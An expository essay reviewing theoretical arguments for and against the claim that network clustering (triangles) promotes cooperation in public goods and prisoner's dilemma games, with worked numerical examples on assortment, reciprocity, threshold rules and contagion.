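# Whether network clustering promotes cooperation in social dilemmas: the theoretical arguments for and against

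## What the question means: dilemmas, networks and clustering

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does. Psychologists, economists, biologists and physicists have all looked for conditions under which people contribute anyway. One long-standing proposal is that cooperation holds up better when a person's neighbours in a network are also neighbours of one another, because cooperators then meet and reinforce each other. Opponents reply that the same ties reinforce free riding just as well, or that the shape of a network has no general effect on cooperation. Much of the disagreement depends on which game people play, what "clustering" refers to and what counts as promoting cooperation.

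Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave the definition its two-part form and illustrated it with pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were asked to walk or cycle instead of driving. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist still breathes everyone else's exhaust, so each resident was better off driving, but all of them were worse off when everyone drove.

Networks matter in social dilemmas because what one person does often affects mainly a few others. *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) gives two examples: smog does most harm close to its source, and members of a social networking site benefit chiefly from what their own contacts post.

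### The two basic games

The simplest dilemma has two players. In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, while a defector gives nothing and incurs no cost. The entries below are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Defecting saves a player c in either column. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), defection strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. Each player then gets 0, though both would get b − c if they cooperated. On a network, a player plays this game separately with each neighbour, so defecting saves c per neighbour and still dominates.

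Many dilemmas involve groups, and the standard model for those is the linear public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount x into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor a and divides it equally among all n players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = e − x + (a/n) × (sum of all contributions)

A dilemma requires *a* to be between 1 and *n*, so that each contributed point returns more than one point to the group but less than one to the contributor.

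To put this game on a network, Suri and Watts replaced the group by a player's own neighbourhood. The numbers they used in their experiment will serve as a running example. Each player has five neighbours and receives 10 points per round, and every contributed point returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.4 to each neighbour:

payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × (own contribution + neighbours' contributions)

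A player who contributes all 10 points gets 4 of them back, for a net loss of 6. His five neighbours receive 4 points each, or 20 in all. Everyone earns 24 if all players contribute everything, and 10 if nobody contributes. A lone free rider among full contributors does best, earning 30, while a lone contributor among free riders earns only 4.

In a single round, a self-interested player contributes nothing, because each point he gives away lowers his own payoff by 0.6, whether his neighbours contribute 0 or 50 points between them. The loss is also the same on every network, because the payoff formula has no term for ties among his neighbours. This argument is only about points, and Dawes stresses that altruism, norms or conscience may still lead people to cooperate. Suri and Watts observe that every position in all their networks looks the same to the player who occupies it, since he sees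 five neighbours and what they gave. If clustering matters in this game, it must do so over several rounds, by changing how the neighbours come to behave.

### Two ways of putting a public good on a network

The running example is a neighbourhood game, in which a player's payoff depends only on his own contribution and those of his direct neighbours. Much of the mathematical literature instead uses the overlapping-group game. In Wang and Su's version (*Public goods games on any population structure*, 2024), each player organises a group consisting of himself and his neighbours, and also joins the groups that his neighbours organise. If every player has five neighbours, each therefore belongs to six groups of six.

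The two games differ in who receives the benefit. Suppose a player spreads his 10 points evenly over his six groups and each pot grows by a factor of 2.4, as implied by a return of 0.4 in a group of six. He still gets 4 points back and others still receive 20. In the neighbourhood game, all 20 go to his direct neighbours. In the overlapping-group game, the split depends on the ties around him. If no two of his neighbours know each other, he shares only two groups with each neighbour, the one he organises and the one the neighbour organises. His neighbours therefore hold 10 of the 30 places that other people occupy in his six groups, and get 6.7 points between them. People two steps away hold the other 20 places and get 13.3 points. If instead he and his neighbours form a clique, a set in which everyone has a tie to everyone else, all six groups contain the same six people and his neighbours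 receive the full 20.

So triangles enter the payoffs directly in one game and not at all in the other. In *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue that clustering should play a part in group games because the payoffs there depend on neighbours of neighbours. A result about one design may not carry over to the other, even though both are called a "public goods game on a network".

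The details of the overlapping design matter when players have different numbers of neighbours. Wang and Su have each player contribute the full amount to every group, then average the player's payoffs over the groups. If all players have the same number of neighbours, this is equivalent to spreading one contribution evenly. If they don't, group sizes differ too, and in a group of two, a factor of 2.4 returns 1.2 points to the giver for each point contributed, which removes the dilemma. The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) reports that on networks where a few players have very many neighbours, the network promotes cooperation more if each cooperator contributes one fixed total across all games than if each contributes a fixed amount per game.

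### Degree and the clustering coefficient

A player's degree is the number of neighbours he has. A network is regular if all players have the same degree, as in the running example, where every player has degree 5. A player's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of his neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. The clustering coefficient of a network is the average of this share over all players.

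The review *The structure and function of complex networks* uses a network of five people as its illustration. The person in the middle, M, has ties to A, B, D and E, and the only other tie joins A and B.

- M has four neighbours, who make six pairs. One pair, A and B, has a tie, so M's value is 1/6.
- A has two neighbours, M and B, and they have a tie, so A's value is 1. The same holds for B.
- D and E have one neighbour each and hence no pairs. By convention their value is 0.

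The average is (1/6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 13/30, or about 0.43.

Another definition pools the counts across the whole network. It divides three times the number of triangles by the number of connected triples, where a triple is one person together with two of their neighbours. Here there is one triangle and there are eight triples, six centred on M and one each on A and B, which gives 3/8, or about 0.38. The averaged version puts more weight on people with few neighbours. The two definitions can differ only on irregular networks, because on a regular network every player has the same number of pairs of neighbours.

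Girvan and Newman (2001) report in *Community structure in social and biological networks* that real networks commonly have clustering coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5. Suri and Watts covered a wider range using networks of 24 players with five neighbours each, from 0.09 in a random regular network to 1 in four separate cliques of six. In the overlapping-group version of the running example, a full contributor gives 20 points to others, and his direct neighbours receive on average 20 × (1 + 2C)/3 of them, where C is the clustering coefficient.

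### Triangles, patches and communities

The word "clustering" has at least two other uses in this literature, and arguments can slide from one to another without notice.

Writers on cooperation often use "clustering" to mean that cooperators form patches. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes how cooperators on a square lattice form compact clusters, whose inner members have no defectors next to them. Such a patch describes which players cooperate. On the usual square lattice, each player's neighbours sit above, below, left and right, and no two of those four are adjacent. The lattice therefore has no triangles and its clustering coefficient is 0, even though patches of cooperators form on it.

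Assortment measures patches of cooperators. It is the extent to which cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. *Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2016) measures it by comparing the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours with the share in the rest of the population. If 12 of the 24 players in the four separate cliques of six cooperate, chance alone would make an average of 11/23, or about 48 per cent, of a cooperator's neighbours cooperators. The clustering coefficient is 1 however the cooperators are arranged, but the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours is 100 per cent if they fill two cliques and 40 per cent (two of five neighbours), which is below chance, if each clique has three.

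Triangles might still make patches of cooperators easier to form or keep. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, describe this as the general view. They tested it on several families of networks and found the dependence of cooperation on the clustering coefficient "far from trivial". The link between clustering and cooperation is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour that doesn't follow from the definition of clustering.

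The remaining use of "clustering" is for communities, which are sets of people with dense ties inside the set and sparse ties to the outside. Girvan and Newman note this usage but avoid it themselves. Communities and triangles often occur together, as they do in the separate cliques, but either can exist alone. If people sit in a ring and each is tied to the two nearest people on either side, three of the six pairs of each person's neighbours are tied. The clustering coefficient is therefore 0.5, although the ring has no natural dividing lines. Communities can also exist without triangles. If two separate sets of ten people are each split into halves of five, and everyone is tied to all five people in the opposite half of their set, everyone has degree 5 and the network has two completely separate communities but no triangles. An experiment that compares cliques with a random network changes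 both community structure and the number of triangles.

From here on, "clustering" without further comment means triangles, as the coefficient measures them.

### What would count as promoting cooperation

Exact models are usually used to test whether cooperators can invade. The modeller starts with a population of defectors, turns one randomly chosen player into a cooperator, and calculates the chance that cooperation takes over completely. If payoffs had no influence on whom people copy, the chance would be 1/N in a population of N, since each player's behaviour would be equally likely to take over. Wang and Su say that evolution favours cooperation when the chance is above 1/N. This threshold is low. With 24 players it is about 4.2 per cent, so a network on which a lone cooperator succeeds 5 per cent of the time meets it, even though 19 of 20 such cooperators disappear. Wang and colleagues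 instead compare a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors with a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. In the models they study, the two criteria agree provided payoffs have only a weak effect on who copies whom.

Simulation studies more often test whether cooperators survive, meaning that some remain after a long run that began with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that the outcome depended strongly on the population's initial composition, so survival from an even start does not guarantee that a single cooperator could invade. Survival also does not imply that cooperation is common, since cooperators may persist in only a few sheltered patches.

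Game theorists ask whether full cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by being the only one to stop cooperating. It never is in a single round, but it can be in a repeated game, because players can make their later contributions depend on what others do now. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who contributes when nobody else ever will loses 6 points a round. Clustering could therefore make full cooperation sustainable on a network whose members never reach it.

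Experiments usually measure cooperation by the average contribution, which can rise from 2 points to 3 without anyone coming close to full cooperation and without play approaching an equilibrium. It is probably the measure that matters most to someone who wants a public good provided, and also the one that the formal theories cover least directly.

Many results come from comparing a network with a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A network can support more cooperation than such a population simply because each player has few neighbours. Isolating the effect of clustering requires comparing networks that have the same size and degree but different numbers of triangles.

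### Copying, responding and planning

A self-interested player gives nothing in a single round on any network, so each theory has to add an assumption about how people choose over time. The theories differ most in this assumption.

In evolutionary models, players tend to copy the behaviour of others who have earned high payoffs, according to some rule. In the running example, a free rider surrounded by contributors earns 30, while each of those contributors earns 20 if all their other neighbours contribute, so they have reason to copy him.

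A conditional cooperator in the same position ignores what his neighbours earned and contributes more when they contribute more. The level of cooperation still depends on the exact form of this response. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) uses response patterns from an experiment to derive, to a first approximation, the expected level of cooperation on a network. Cooperation rises with average degree if people respond to the number of cooperators around them, but is about 35 per cent on every network if they respond to the fraction. Neither formula includes clustering. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared many rules for changing behaviour and found that the network had no effect under rules that don't depend on neighbours' payoffs.

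Finally, players may plan ahead. Macy, Benard and Flache's *Learning* distinguishes "backward-looking" models, in which past results shape behaviour, from forward-looking ones, in which people calculate what their choices will bring. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) uses a forward-looking model. Its players predict their future payoffs, and cooperation takes over when the return on it exceeds a threshold that grows with the average number of neighbours. A planner in the running example gives up 6 points now only if he expects to gain more than that later from his neighbours' reaction. If five full contributors respond to his free riding by contributing nothing for one round, he loses 20 points.

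## The argument that cooperators gain by meeting one another

The oldest argument that population structure helps cooperation comes from evolutionary biology and doesn't involve triangles. If cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, they receive more help, and a large enough difference outweighs the cost of helping. W. D. Hamilton formalized this idea for relatives in 1964. In the notation of *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (2021), a gene for helping spreads if c < b × r, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the recipient has the same gene by descent from a common ancestor.

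Kinship is only one reason why cooperators might meet one another. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza later studied assortative meeting in its own right, and the same inequality holds if r stands for assortment from any source.

### The assortment condition

Suppose a share p of a large population cooperates. A player meets someone of his own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

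- A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p and earns b[r + (1 − r)p] − c on average.
- A defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p and earns b(1 − r)p on average.

Cooperators earn rb − c more than defectors, so they do better if rb > c. This difference does not depend on the share p, so rare cooperators need no more assortment than common ones. With r = 0, defectors earn c more than cooperators. Bergstrom (2002) reaches the same conclusion for larger groups, where selfish behaviour prevails if groups form at random. Forces that can reverse this include assortative matching, long-lived groups and norms backed by punishment.

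Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, give the version for a linear public goods game. A cooperator pays c and each of the n group members, himself included, receives b/n. When cooperators are rare in the population, a cooperator's group contains 1 + (n − 1)r of them on average, so cooperation pays if

b(1 + (n − 1)r)/n > c.

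In the running example, n = 6 and, for each contributed point, c = 1 and b/n = 0.4. The condition becomes 0.4(1 + 5r) > 1, or r > 0.3. A player loses 6 points net by contributing and gains 4 from each contributing neighbour, so contributors earn more than free riders if they have, on average, over 1.5 more contributing neighbours.

On a regular network, r is the share of contributors among contributors' neighbours minus their share among free riders' neighbours. The table again shows 12 contributors in the four separate cliques of six, now with what contributors and free riders earn.

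| Contributors in each clique | r | Average contributor earns | Average free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 24 | 10 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | −0.2 | 12 | 22 |

In the middle row, r is just above the threshold and contributors earn slightly more on average than free riders, although within each clique the free riders earn 10 points more than the contributors. Contributing spreads if prosperous cliques grow at the expense of poor ones, and dies out if players look only at their own clique and copy whoever earns most there. The condition rb > c compares averages across the whole population, but competition within cliques can entirely cancel the benefit of assortment.

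### A cluster of reciprocators among defectors

An r of 0.3 is a demanding requirement, but Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 that repetition reduces it sharply. Axelrod worked out the best-known example in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a pair plays 10 rounds on average. A few newcomers play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the partner's previous move, in a population where everyone else always defects.

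- Two defectors get 1 point a round, or 10 points each over the whole game.
- A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine later rounds that he can expect, for a total of 9.
- Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points a round, or 30 points each.

A lone newcomer therefore scores 9 while the natives score 10, and fails. But if a share p of each newcomer's games is with other newcomers, his average score is 30p + 9(1 − p). The natives still score 10 because the newcomers are too few to affect their average. The newcomers do better than the natives if p is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

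The share of games that reciprocators must play with one another to outscore defectors falls as games get longer. A reciprocator loses 1 point, once, when its first offer of cooperation is not returned, while two reciprocators each gain 2 points per round over mutual defection. If w is the chance of another round, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2/(1 − w)). It is 1 in 3 for a single round, 1 in 5 for w = 0.5 and 1 in 21 for w = 0.9. Axelrod also considers w = 0.99654, where half of all games last at least 200 rounds, and puts the threshold at one game in a thousand. The formula gives 1 in 579, so his figure is a little too low, but reciprocators still need very little assortment when games last that long.

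Axelrod proves that a cluster of defectors cannot displace tit for tat once it has taken over. More generally, if a "nice" strategy, one that is never the first to defect, can hold out against any lone newcomer, it can hold out against a cluster of any size. A newcomer's score is a weighted average of what it gets from other newcomers and from natives. Natives score 30 with each other, and no strategy does better than that against itself, since even taking turns at exploitation yields only 2.5 points a round. No newcomer gets more than 30 from a native either, because a lone newcomer would then have succeeded. A newcomer's average therefore cannot exceed the 30 that natives score with each other.

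Over ten rounds, a defector gets 14 points from a tit-for-tat player, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, but only 10 from another defector. If a share p of its games is with other defectors, it averages 14 − 4p points per game. Meeting their own kind therefore makes cooperators better off and defectors worse off, which is a reason to expect assortment to favour cooperation rather than whatever behaviour came first.

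With these payoffs, however, tit for tat resists lone newcomers only if w is at least 2/3. The population must also keep enough players who retaliate. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both score 30 when they meet, so selection favours neither and the number of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards. A defector scores 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, a lone defector averages more than 30 and can enter. Axelrod suggests that if the ability to retaliate reduces a player's payoff, players surrounded by nice strategies may do better to give it up.

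### From assortment to triangles

Axelrod states that pairing in his model is not random. Newcomers account for a negligible part of the natives' interactions but a substantial part of one another's. He gives the example of a business school class whose graduates bring reciprocity to the firms they join and often deal with one another because they have not dispersed too widely. The share p of a newcomer's interactions that are with other newcomers is an input to the calculation.

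The argument needs support when it is extended to networks. In explaining why results like Axelrod's led people to expect more cooperation on clustered networks, Suri and Watts write of "preferential interaction and hence network clustering". The "hence" does not follow, because clustering alone does not make contributors more likely to be neighbours. If k contributors are placed at random on any of their 24-player networks, a contributor's neighbour is a contributor with probability (k − 1)/23, and a free rider's neighbour is a contributor with probability k/23. The difference between the two, r, therefore averages −1/23 on all of the networks, from the separate cliques to the random regular network. In a large population, the average is zero. Even the variance of r is the same on all regular networks of a given size and degree, because it depends only on how many pairs of ties share a player.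 Triangles affect only finer features of the distribution, such as its skewness.

Tit for tat also does not need triangles to get started in a population this small. If three tit-for-tat players are placed at random among 21 defectors and everyone plays Axelrod's game with each neighbour, the tit-for-tat players average 10.8 points per game and the defectors 10.5. This is again true of every network in the set.

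So something has to sort the players before triangles can matter. One candidate is local copying, which triangles turn into assortment in the running example. Suppose that everyone free rides except one contributor, X. His neighbour Y copies him, and then Z, a neighbour of Y, copies Y. If the surrounding network has no triangles or squares, the three form a chain and earn 8, 12 and 8 points. In a clique, Z also has a tie to X, and all three earn 12. Free riders far from any contributor earn 10, so all three contributors do better than them in the clique, but only Y does in the chain.

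But triangles also concentrate the benefits on the same free riders. The clique's three free riders each have three contributing neighbours and earn 22, whereas a free rider next to the chain has only one and earns 14. Someone who compares himself with the highest earner nearby therefore has more reason to free ride in the clique. Triangles increase both assortment and the temptation to free ride, and which effect is stronger depends on the copying rule.

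Kinship is another candidate, by way of Hamilton's idea of limited dispersal. If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives, and a gene for helping neighbours indiscriminately will often help copies of itself. Boyd and colleagues use a standard approximation for the resulting relatedness,

r ≈ 1/(1 + 2nm),

where n is the size of a large, partly isolated group and m is the share of its members that outsiders replace in each generation. With m at 1 per cent, a group of 100 has a relatedness of 1/3 and a group of 1,000 about 0.05. To reach the 0.3 of the running example, a group must take in fewer than about 1.2 immigrants per generation, whatever its size. The model also lets groups with many cooperators outgrow the others. Boyd and colleagues call their results a best case for this reason, since altruism cannot evolve in the same model if group sizes are fixed.

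In this account, isolation produces the assortment. If people copy only within their own community, each community eventually becomes uniform, whether the communities are separate cliques or the triangle-free sets of ten described earlier.

Cooperators can also choose whom to deal with. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, study players whose level of cooperation ranges from 0 to 1. Players move towards their neighbours' levels, giving more weight to neighbours with higher payoffs. Ties adjust quickly, and the strength of each tie is the average of the two players' levels, so it is 1 between full cooperators, 1/2 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between full defectors. In a simulation with 11 players, b = 5 and c = 1, the population settled on a higher common level of cooperation than when all ties stayed fixed.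 Both versions began with equal ties between all players, and therefore with every possible triangle, so only the adjustment of ties can explain the difference.

Unlike Hamilton's condition, the condition in this model depends on how common cooperators are. In a population of full cooperators, in share p, and full defectors, a cooperator earns bp − c(1 + p)/2 per member of the population and a defector earns bp/2, so cooperators are ahead if p > c/(b − c). In the running example, a contributor gives each neighbour 4 points at a net cost of 1.2 per neighbour, which puts the threshold at 43 per cent. Strengthening ties to cooperators can greatly increase cooperation in a population that already has many of them, but it does not help a lone cooperator, who has no other cooperators to strengthen ties with.

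*Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* (2011) simulates players who pass on help to third parties. These players had to be closely tied to one another to resist defectors, but they also needed a few contacts with other groups for the behaviour to spread. The results suggest that assortment in general protects cooperators but, past some point, also keeps cooperation from spreading to other groups.

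### Larger groups

In a pair, a reciprocator can withhold help from the person who defected, but a member of a larger group can only stop contributing, which also hurts the members who did contribute. Boyd and Richerson asked in 1988 whether assortment could still help reciprocity become established. In the group version of tit for tat, a player contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as enough members contributed in the previous round. Boyd and colleagues describe the 1988 model as forming groups by sampling individuals with a constant relatedness to each other.

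Take the strictest rule, under which a player continues only if everybody contributed. When reciprocators are rare, each of the other n − 1 members is one with probability r, independently, so all of them are with probability r^(n−1). Let contributing cost a player 6 points net and give the others 20 between them, as in the running example. The group plays T rounds. Reciprocators then earn more than defectors if

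20r − 6 + 14(T − 1)r^(n−1) > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first round, and the last is the gain of 14 points a round in groups where everyone keeps contributing. With r = 0.1, a pair needs 4 rounds, a group of three 30, a group of four 287 and a group of six 28,573. Each extra member multiplies the number of rounds needed by about ten, because that member must also be a reciprocator and has only a one-in-ten chance of being one.

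Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that this is too pessimistic. If relatedness comes from limited migration, members of a group resemble one another for a common reason, so when two of them share a gene by descent, a third is more likely to have it too. This concentrates reciprocators in fewer groups, and more of those groups pass the threshold. The next table applies both assumptions to a group of six with r = 0.1, using the probabilities Boyd and colleagues derive for rare cooperators under limited migration.

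| Players continue if | Rounds needed, independent members | Rounds needed, limited migration |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 6 contributed | 22 | 13 |
| all 6 contributed | 28,573 | 574 |

The two columns have the same average assortment but differ in whether a cooperator's companions resemble each other as well as him. This difference may be the most promising basis for arguing that triangles help cooperators, since on a clustered network a player's neighbours can copy one another directly and so become alike. Whether they do so is still a conjecture, but the comparison shows that r alone cannot determine whether cooperators gain when contributions depend on a threshold.

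For long games in large groups, the simple rule of the title gives the relatedness that reciprocators need as roughly

R = −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((T − 1)g/l) − ln(1 − θ)],

where θ is the fraction of members who must contribute, g is a cooperator's gain per round when exactly that fraction does, and l is the loss of a lone contributor. Group size does not appear. If g equals l and the group plays 100 rounds, the requirement is about 0.10 for θ = 0.4 and 0.26 for θ = 0.8. Tolerant reciprocators can therefore get a foothold in sizeable groups with modest assortment.

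However, under a rule that tolerates many free riders, the population settles into a mixture where many people, possibly most, contribute nothing. Boyd and colleagues compare this to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They think near-universal cooperation is more likely to rest on punishment, because a minority of punishers can induce everyone else to contribute.

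In their hunter-gatherer model, a modest number of interactions lets tolerant cooperators increase in bands of 10 unless relatedness is very low, but bands of 40 require a very large number when relatedness is low. If the benefit is only twice the cost and players keep contributing as long as at least three in ten do, no number of rounds is enough, because cooperators lose in every band where fewer than half contribute. Cooperators can invade at the higher published estimates of relatedness among foragers but not at the lower ones. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, complain more broadly that theorists in this literature credit mechanisms with supporting large-scale cooperation when those mechanisms weaken quickly as groups grow.

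*Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (2010) finds that when players can contribute any amount, instead of all or nothing, reciprocity succeeds from a much wider range of starting populations and benefits far more from assortment. But this graded reciprocity can realistically invade a population of defectors only if the return on a contribution is close to its upper limit, where a giver gets back almost everything he puts in. In the running example he gets back only 40 per cent.

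## Reinforcement and contagion among conditional cooperators

The assortment argument is based on what cooperators and defectors earn, whereas conditional cooperators respond to what their neighbours contribute. Suri and Watts give two informal arguments that this behaviour should make cooperation depend on the network, along with an objection to each. In the reinforcement argument, neighbours who also interact with each other sustain one another's contributions. In the contagion argument, a rise in one person's contribution spreads along ties to people that person has never met.

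### Neighbours who sustain one another

On a network, the group version of tit for tat becomes a threshold rule, under which a player cooperates if at least X neighbours cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects. Suri and Watts credit such rules to Watts's book *Small Worlds* (1999) and to Glance and Huberman's *The Outbreak of Cooperation* (1993).

If a contributor's neighbours also know one another, each sees the others' contributions and has more reason to keep contributing. Neighbours who don't know one another each depend on a different set of people, any of whom may free ride. Suri and Watts conclude that, on this argument, a clustered network should better resist invasion by defectors.

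Clustering allows a smaller group of conditional cooperators to sustain cooperation. Suppose players cooperate if at least three neighbours did so last round, and everyone outside a small group defects. The group keeps cooperating only if each member has at least three neighbours inside it. Four people who all know one another meet this condition. Without triangles, the smallest such group has six people, because two neighbours who each need three cooperating neighbours cannot share any of them. In general, a threshold of X requires a group of at least X + 1 people with triangles and 2X without. Watts's simulations are consistent with this. *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (2024) reports that he found generalized tit for tat survived among defectors if clustering was high enough, and died out once the share of randomly rewired ties passed a critical value.

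Suri and Watts object that conditional cooperation "cuts both ways", leading as easily to defection as to cooperation. The argument therefore assumes that people start out cooperating. The group sizes above also apply to defectors if everyone has five neighbours, because a player with a threshold of three then defects whenever at least three neighbours defected. Four defectors who are all neighbours of one another can therefore keep defecting in a population of cooperators, while in a network without triangles it takes six.

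### A calculation with thresholds

Suppose each person in the four separate cliques of six cooperates if at least 3 of their 5 neighbours cooperated in the last round. In a clique with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating neighbours and each defector has k.

- If k is 4 or more, everyone sees at least 3 cooperators, and the whole clique cooperates from the next round on.
- If k is 2 or less, everyone sees at most 2, and the whole clique defects.
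- If k is 3, the cooperators see 2 and stop while the defectors see 3 and start. The two halves swap roles every round, so half the clique always cooperates.

If each player starts as a cooperator with probability 0.4, a clique has 4 or more cooperators with probability 0.179 and exactly 3 with probability 0.276. Long-run cooperation therefore averages 0.179 + 0.276/2, or about 32 per cent. Evenly split cliques alternate only because everyone moves at once. If players revise one at a time, the first to move tips such a clique towards full cooperation or full defection with equal probability, so the average is the same.

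For comparison, consider a large population in which everyone draws five new neighbours each round. If a share p cooperates now, the share in the next round is the probability that at least 3 of 5 random people cooperate:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

In the mixed population, cooperation that starts at 40 per cent falls to 32, 19, 5 and 0.1 per cent in successive rounds. If it starts at 60 per cent, it rises to 68, 81, 95 and 99.9 per cent. The cliques change by the same amount in the first round but then stay at 32 or 68 per cent. Clustering here roughly preserves the starting state, so some cooperation survives when most people start as defectors, and some defection survives when most start as cooperators.

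The rule of 3 in 5 treats the two behaviours alike, so other rules are worth testing. The comparison also changes more than the number of triangles, because cliques are closed communities with fixed neighbours. The triangle-free sets of ten described earlier, in which each person is tied to the five people in the opposite half, help separate these effects. The table gives the long-run average percentage of cooperators when everyone moves at once.

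| Cooperate if at least | Start | Cliques of six | Triangle-free sets of ten | Neighbours redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 did | 40 | 77 | 66 | 100 |
| 2 of 5 did | 60 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| 3 of 5 did | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 did | 60 | 68 | 68 | 100 |
| 4 of 5 did | 40 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 did | 60 | 23 | 34 | 0 |

Closed communities preserve some cooperation wherever the mixed population would lose it all, and some defection wherever the mixed population would reach full cooperation. They do so with or without triangles, so in this calculation the communities' isolation preserves the starting state and triangles contribute nothing. Under the demanding rule of 4 in 5, the triangle-free communities even retain more cooperation than the cliques.

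### Contributions that spread

The contagion argument begins with a conditional cooperator, A, whose neighbours mostly contribute. A contributes more in response, which gives A's remaining neighbours a reason to contribute more, then their neighbours, and so on. Fowler and Christakis claimed in 2010 that such effects reach people three steps away, but Suri and Watts's experiments did not support this.

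Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't favour clustering. If everyone has five neighbours and the network has no triangles or other short loops, each person has 5 people at one step, 20 at two and 80 at three. In a clique of six, a person can reach only the other five. Triangles strengthen reinforcement by directing influence back to the same few people, which also limits how far it spreads. Suri and Watts infer only that, if cooperation is contagious, features of the network other than local clustering should matter too.

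They object that the argument assumes tight coupling between neighbours. In a coordination game, such as choosing a messaging app that only works if friends have it too, B loses by not matching A. When A changes, B has a clear incentive to change, and then so does C, who knows only B. A social dilemma gives B no such incentive. If A raises his contribution from 0 to 10 in the running example, B earns 4 points more, but B still loses 0.6 for every point he contributes. He can keep the gain without contributing more, in which case A's change does not affect C.

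Suppose B still responds, but only in part: everyone has five neighbours and contributes 1 point plus half of those neighbours' average contribution in the previous round. If A gives 10 points more for one round, the average among B's neighbours rises by 2 points, so B gives 1 point more in the next round. If C is a neighbour of B but not of A, and shares no other neighbour with A, C then gives 0.1 points more. The effect on any one person falls to a tenth with each step away from A.

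The total effect doesn't depend on the network at all. Each person's contribution counts for one fifth of the average that each of his five neighbours sees, so it raises next round's total by half its own size, whoever those neighbours are. The population's average contribution therefore follows

next average = 1 + 0.5 × current average

on cliques, on random regular networks and on everything between. Triangles affect who responds and when, but not the sum. The same holds for any response in a straight line, provided that everyone responds alike, has the same number of neighbours and stays between 0 and 10 points. For clustering to change average contributions among identical conditional cooperators on a regular network, their response must have a bend in it, and a threshold is the extreme case.

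Clustering also has little effect in a model where help passes along chains. In *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity* (2011), players who receive help then help someone else. Cooperation was stable under slightly less strict conditions on networks with many triangles than on random networks with nearly the same degrees.

### When a dilemma becomes a coordination game

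The loose-coupling objection is about payoffs in points. People may also care about reciprocity, and that can change the game they are in fact playing. Suppose that a player in the donation game feels guilt worth g when he defects on someone who cooperates, but none when he defects on a defector. His payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
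| **Defect** | b − g | 0 |

If g is less than c, defecting is still better whatever the other player does. If g exceeds c, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

In the running example, a player who contributes all 10 points loses 6 net, or 1.2 per neighbour. Assume that players contribute either everything or nothing, and that a free rider feels guilt equivalent to losing g points for each neighbour who contributes. A player then contributes when g times the number of contributing neighbours is at least 6. If g is below 1.2, he never contributes. If g is at least 2 but below 3, he needs three contributing neighbours, which is the rule in the calculation above.

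Unconditional altruism raises contributions without making anyone's choice depend on anyone else's, so it does not support the contagion argument. Someone who values each point that a neighbour receives at more than 0.3 of his own contributes whatever his neighbours do, because 20 × 0.3 = 6.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives a related condition for a prisoner's dilemma between players who care about efficiency and are unsure how altruistic the other is. When the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to defect, a player has more reason to cooperate as he becomes more confident that the other will. A cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can then exist with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is. In the donation game, the fear and the temptation are equal in points, since defecting saves c against either kind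 of partner, but guilt reduces the temptation, so the fear outweighs it. Hashidate also finds that cooperation survives only if players are confident enough in their beliefs, and that it can break down even when those beliefs are correct and support it.

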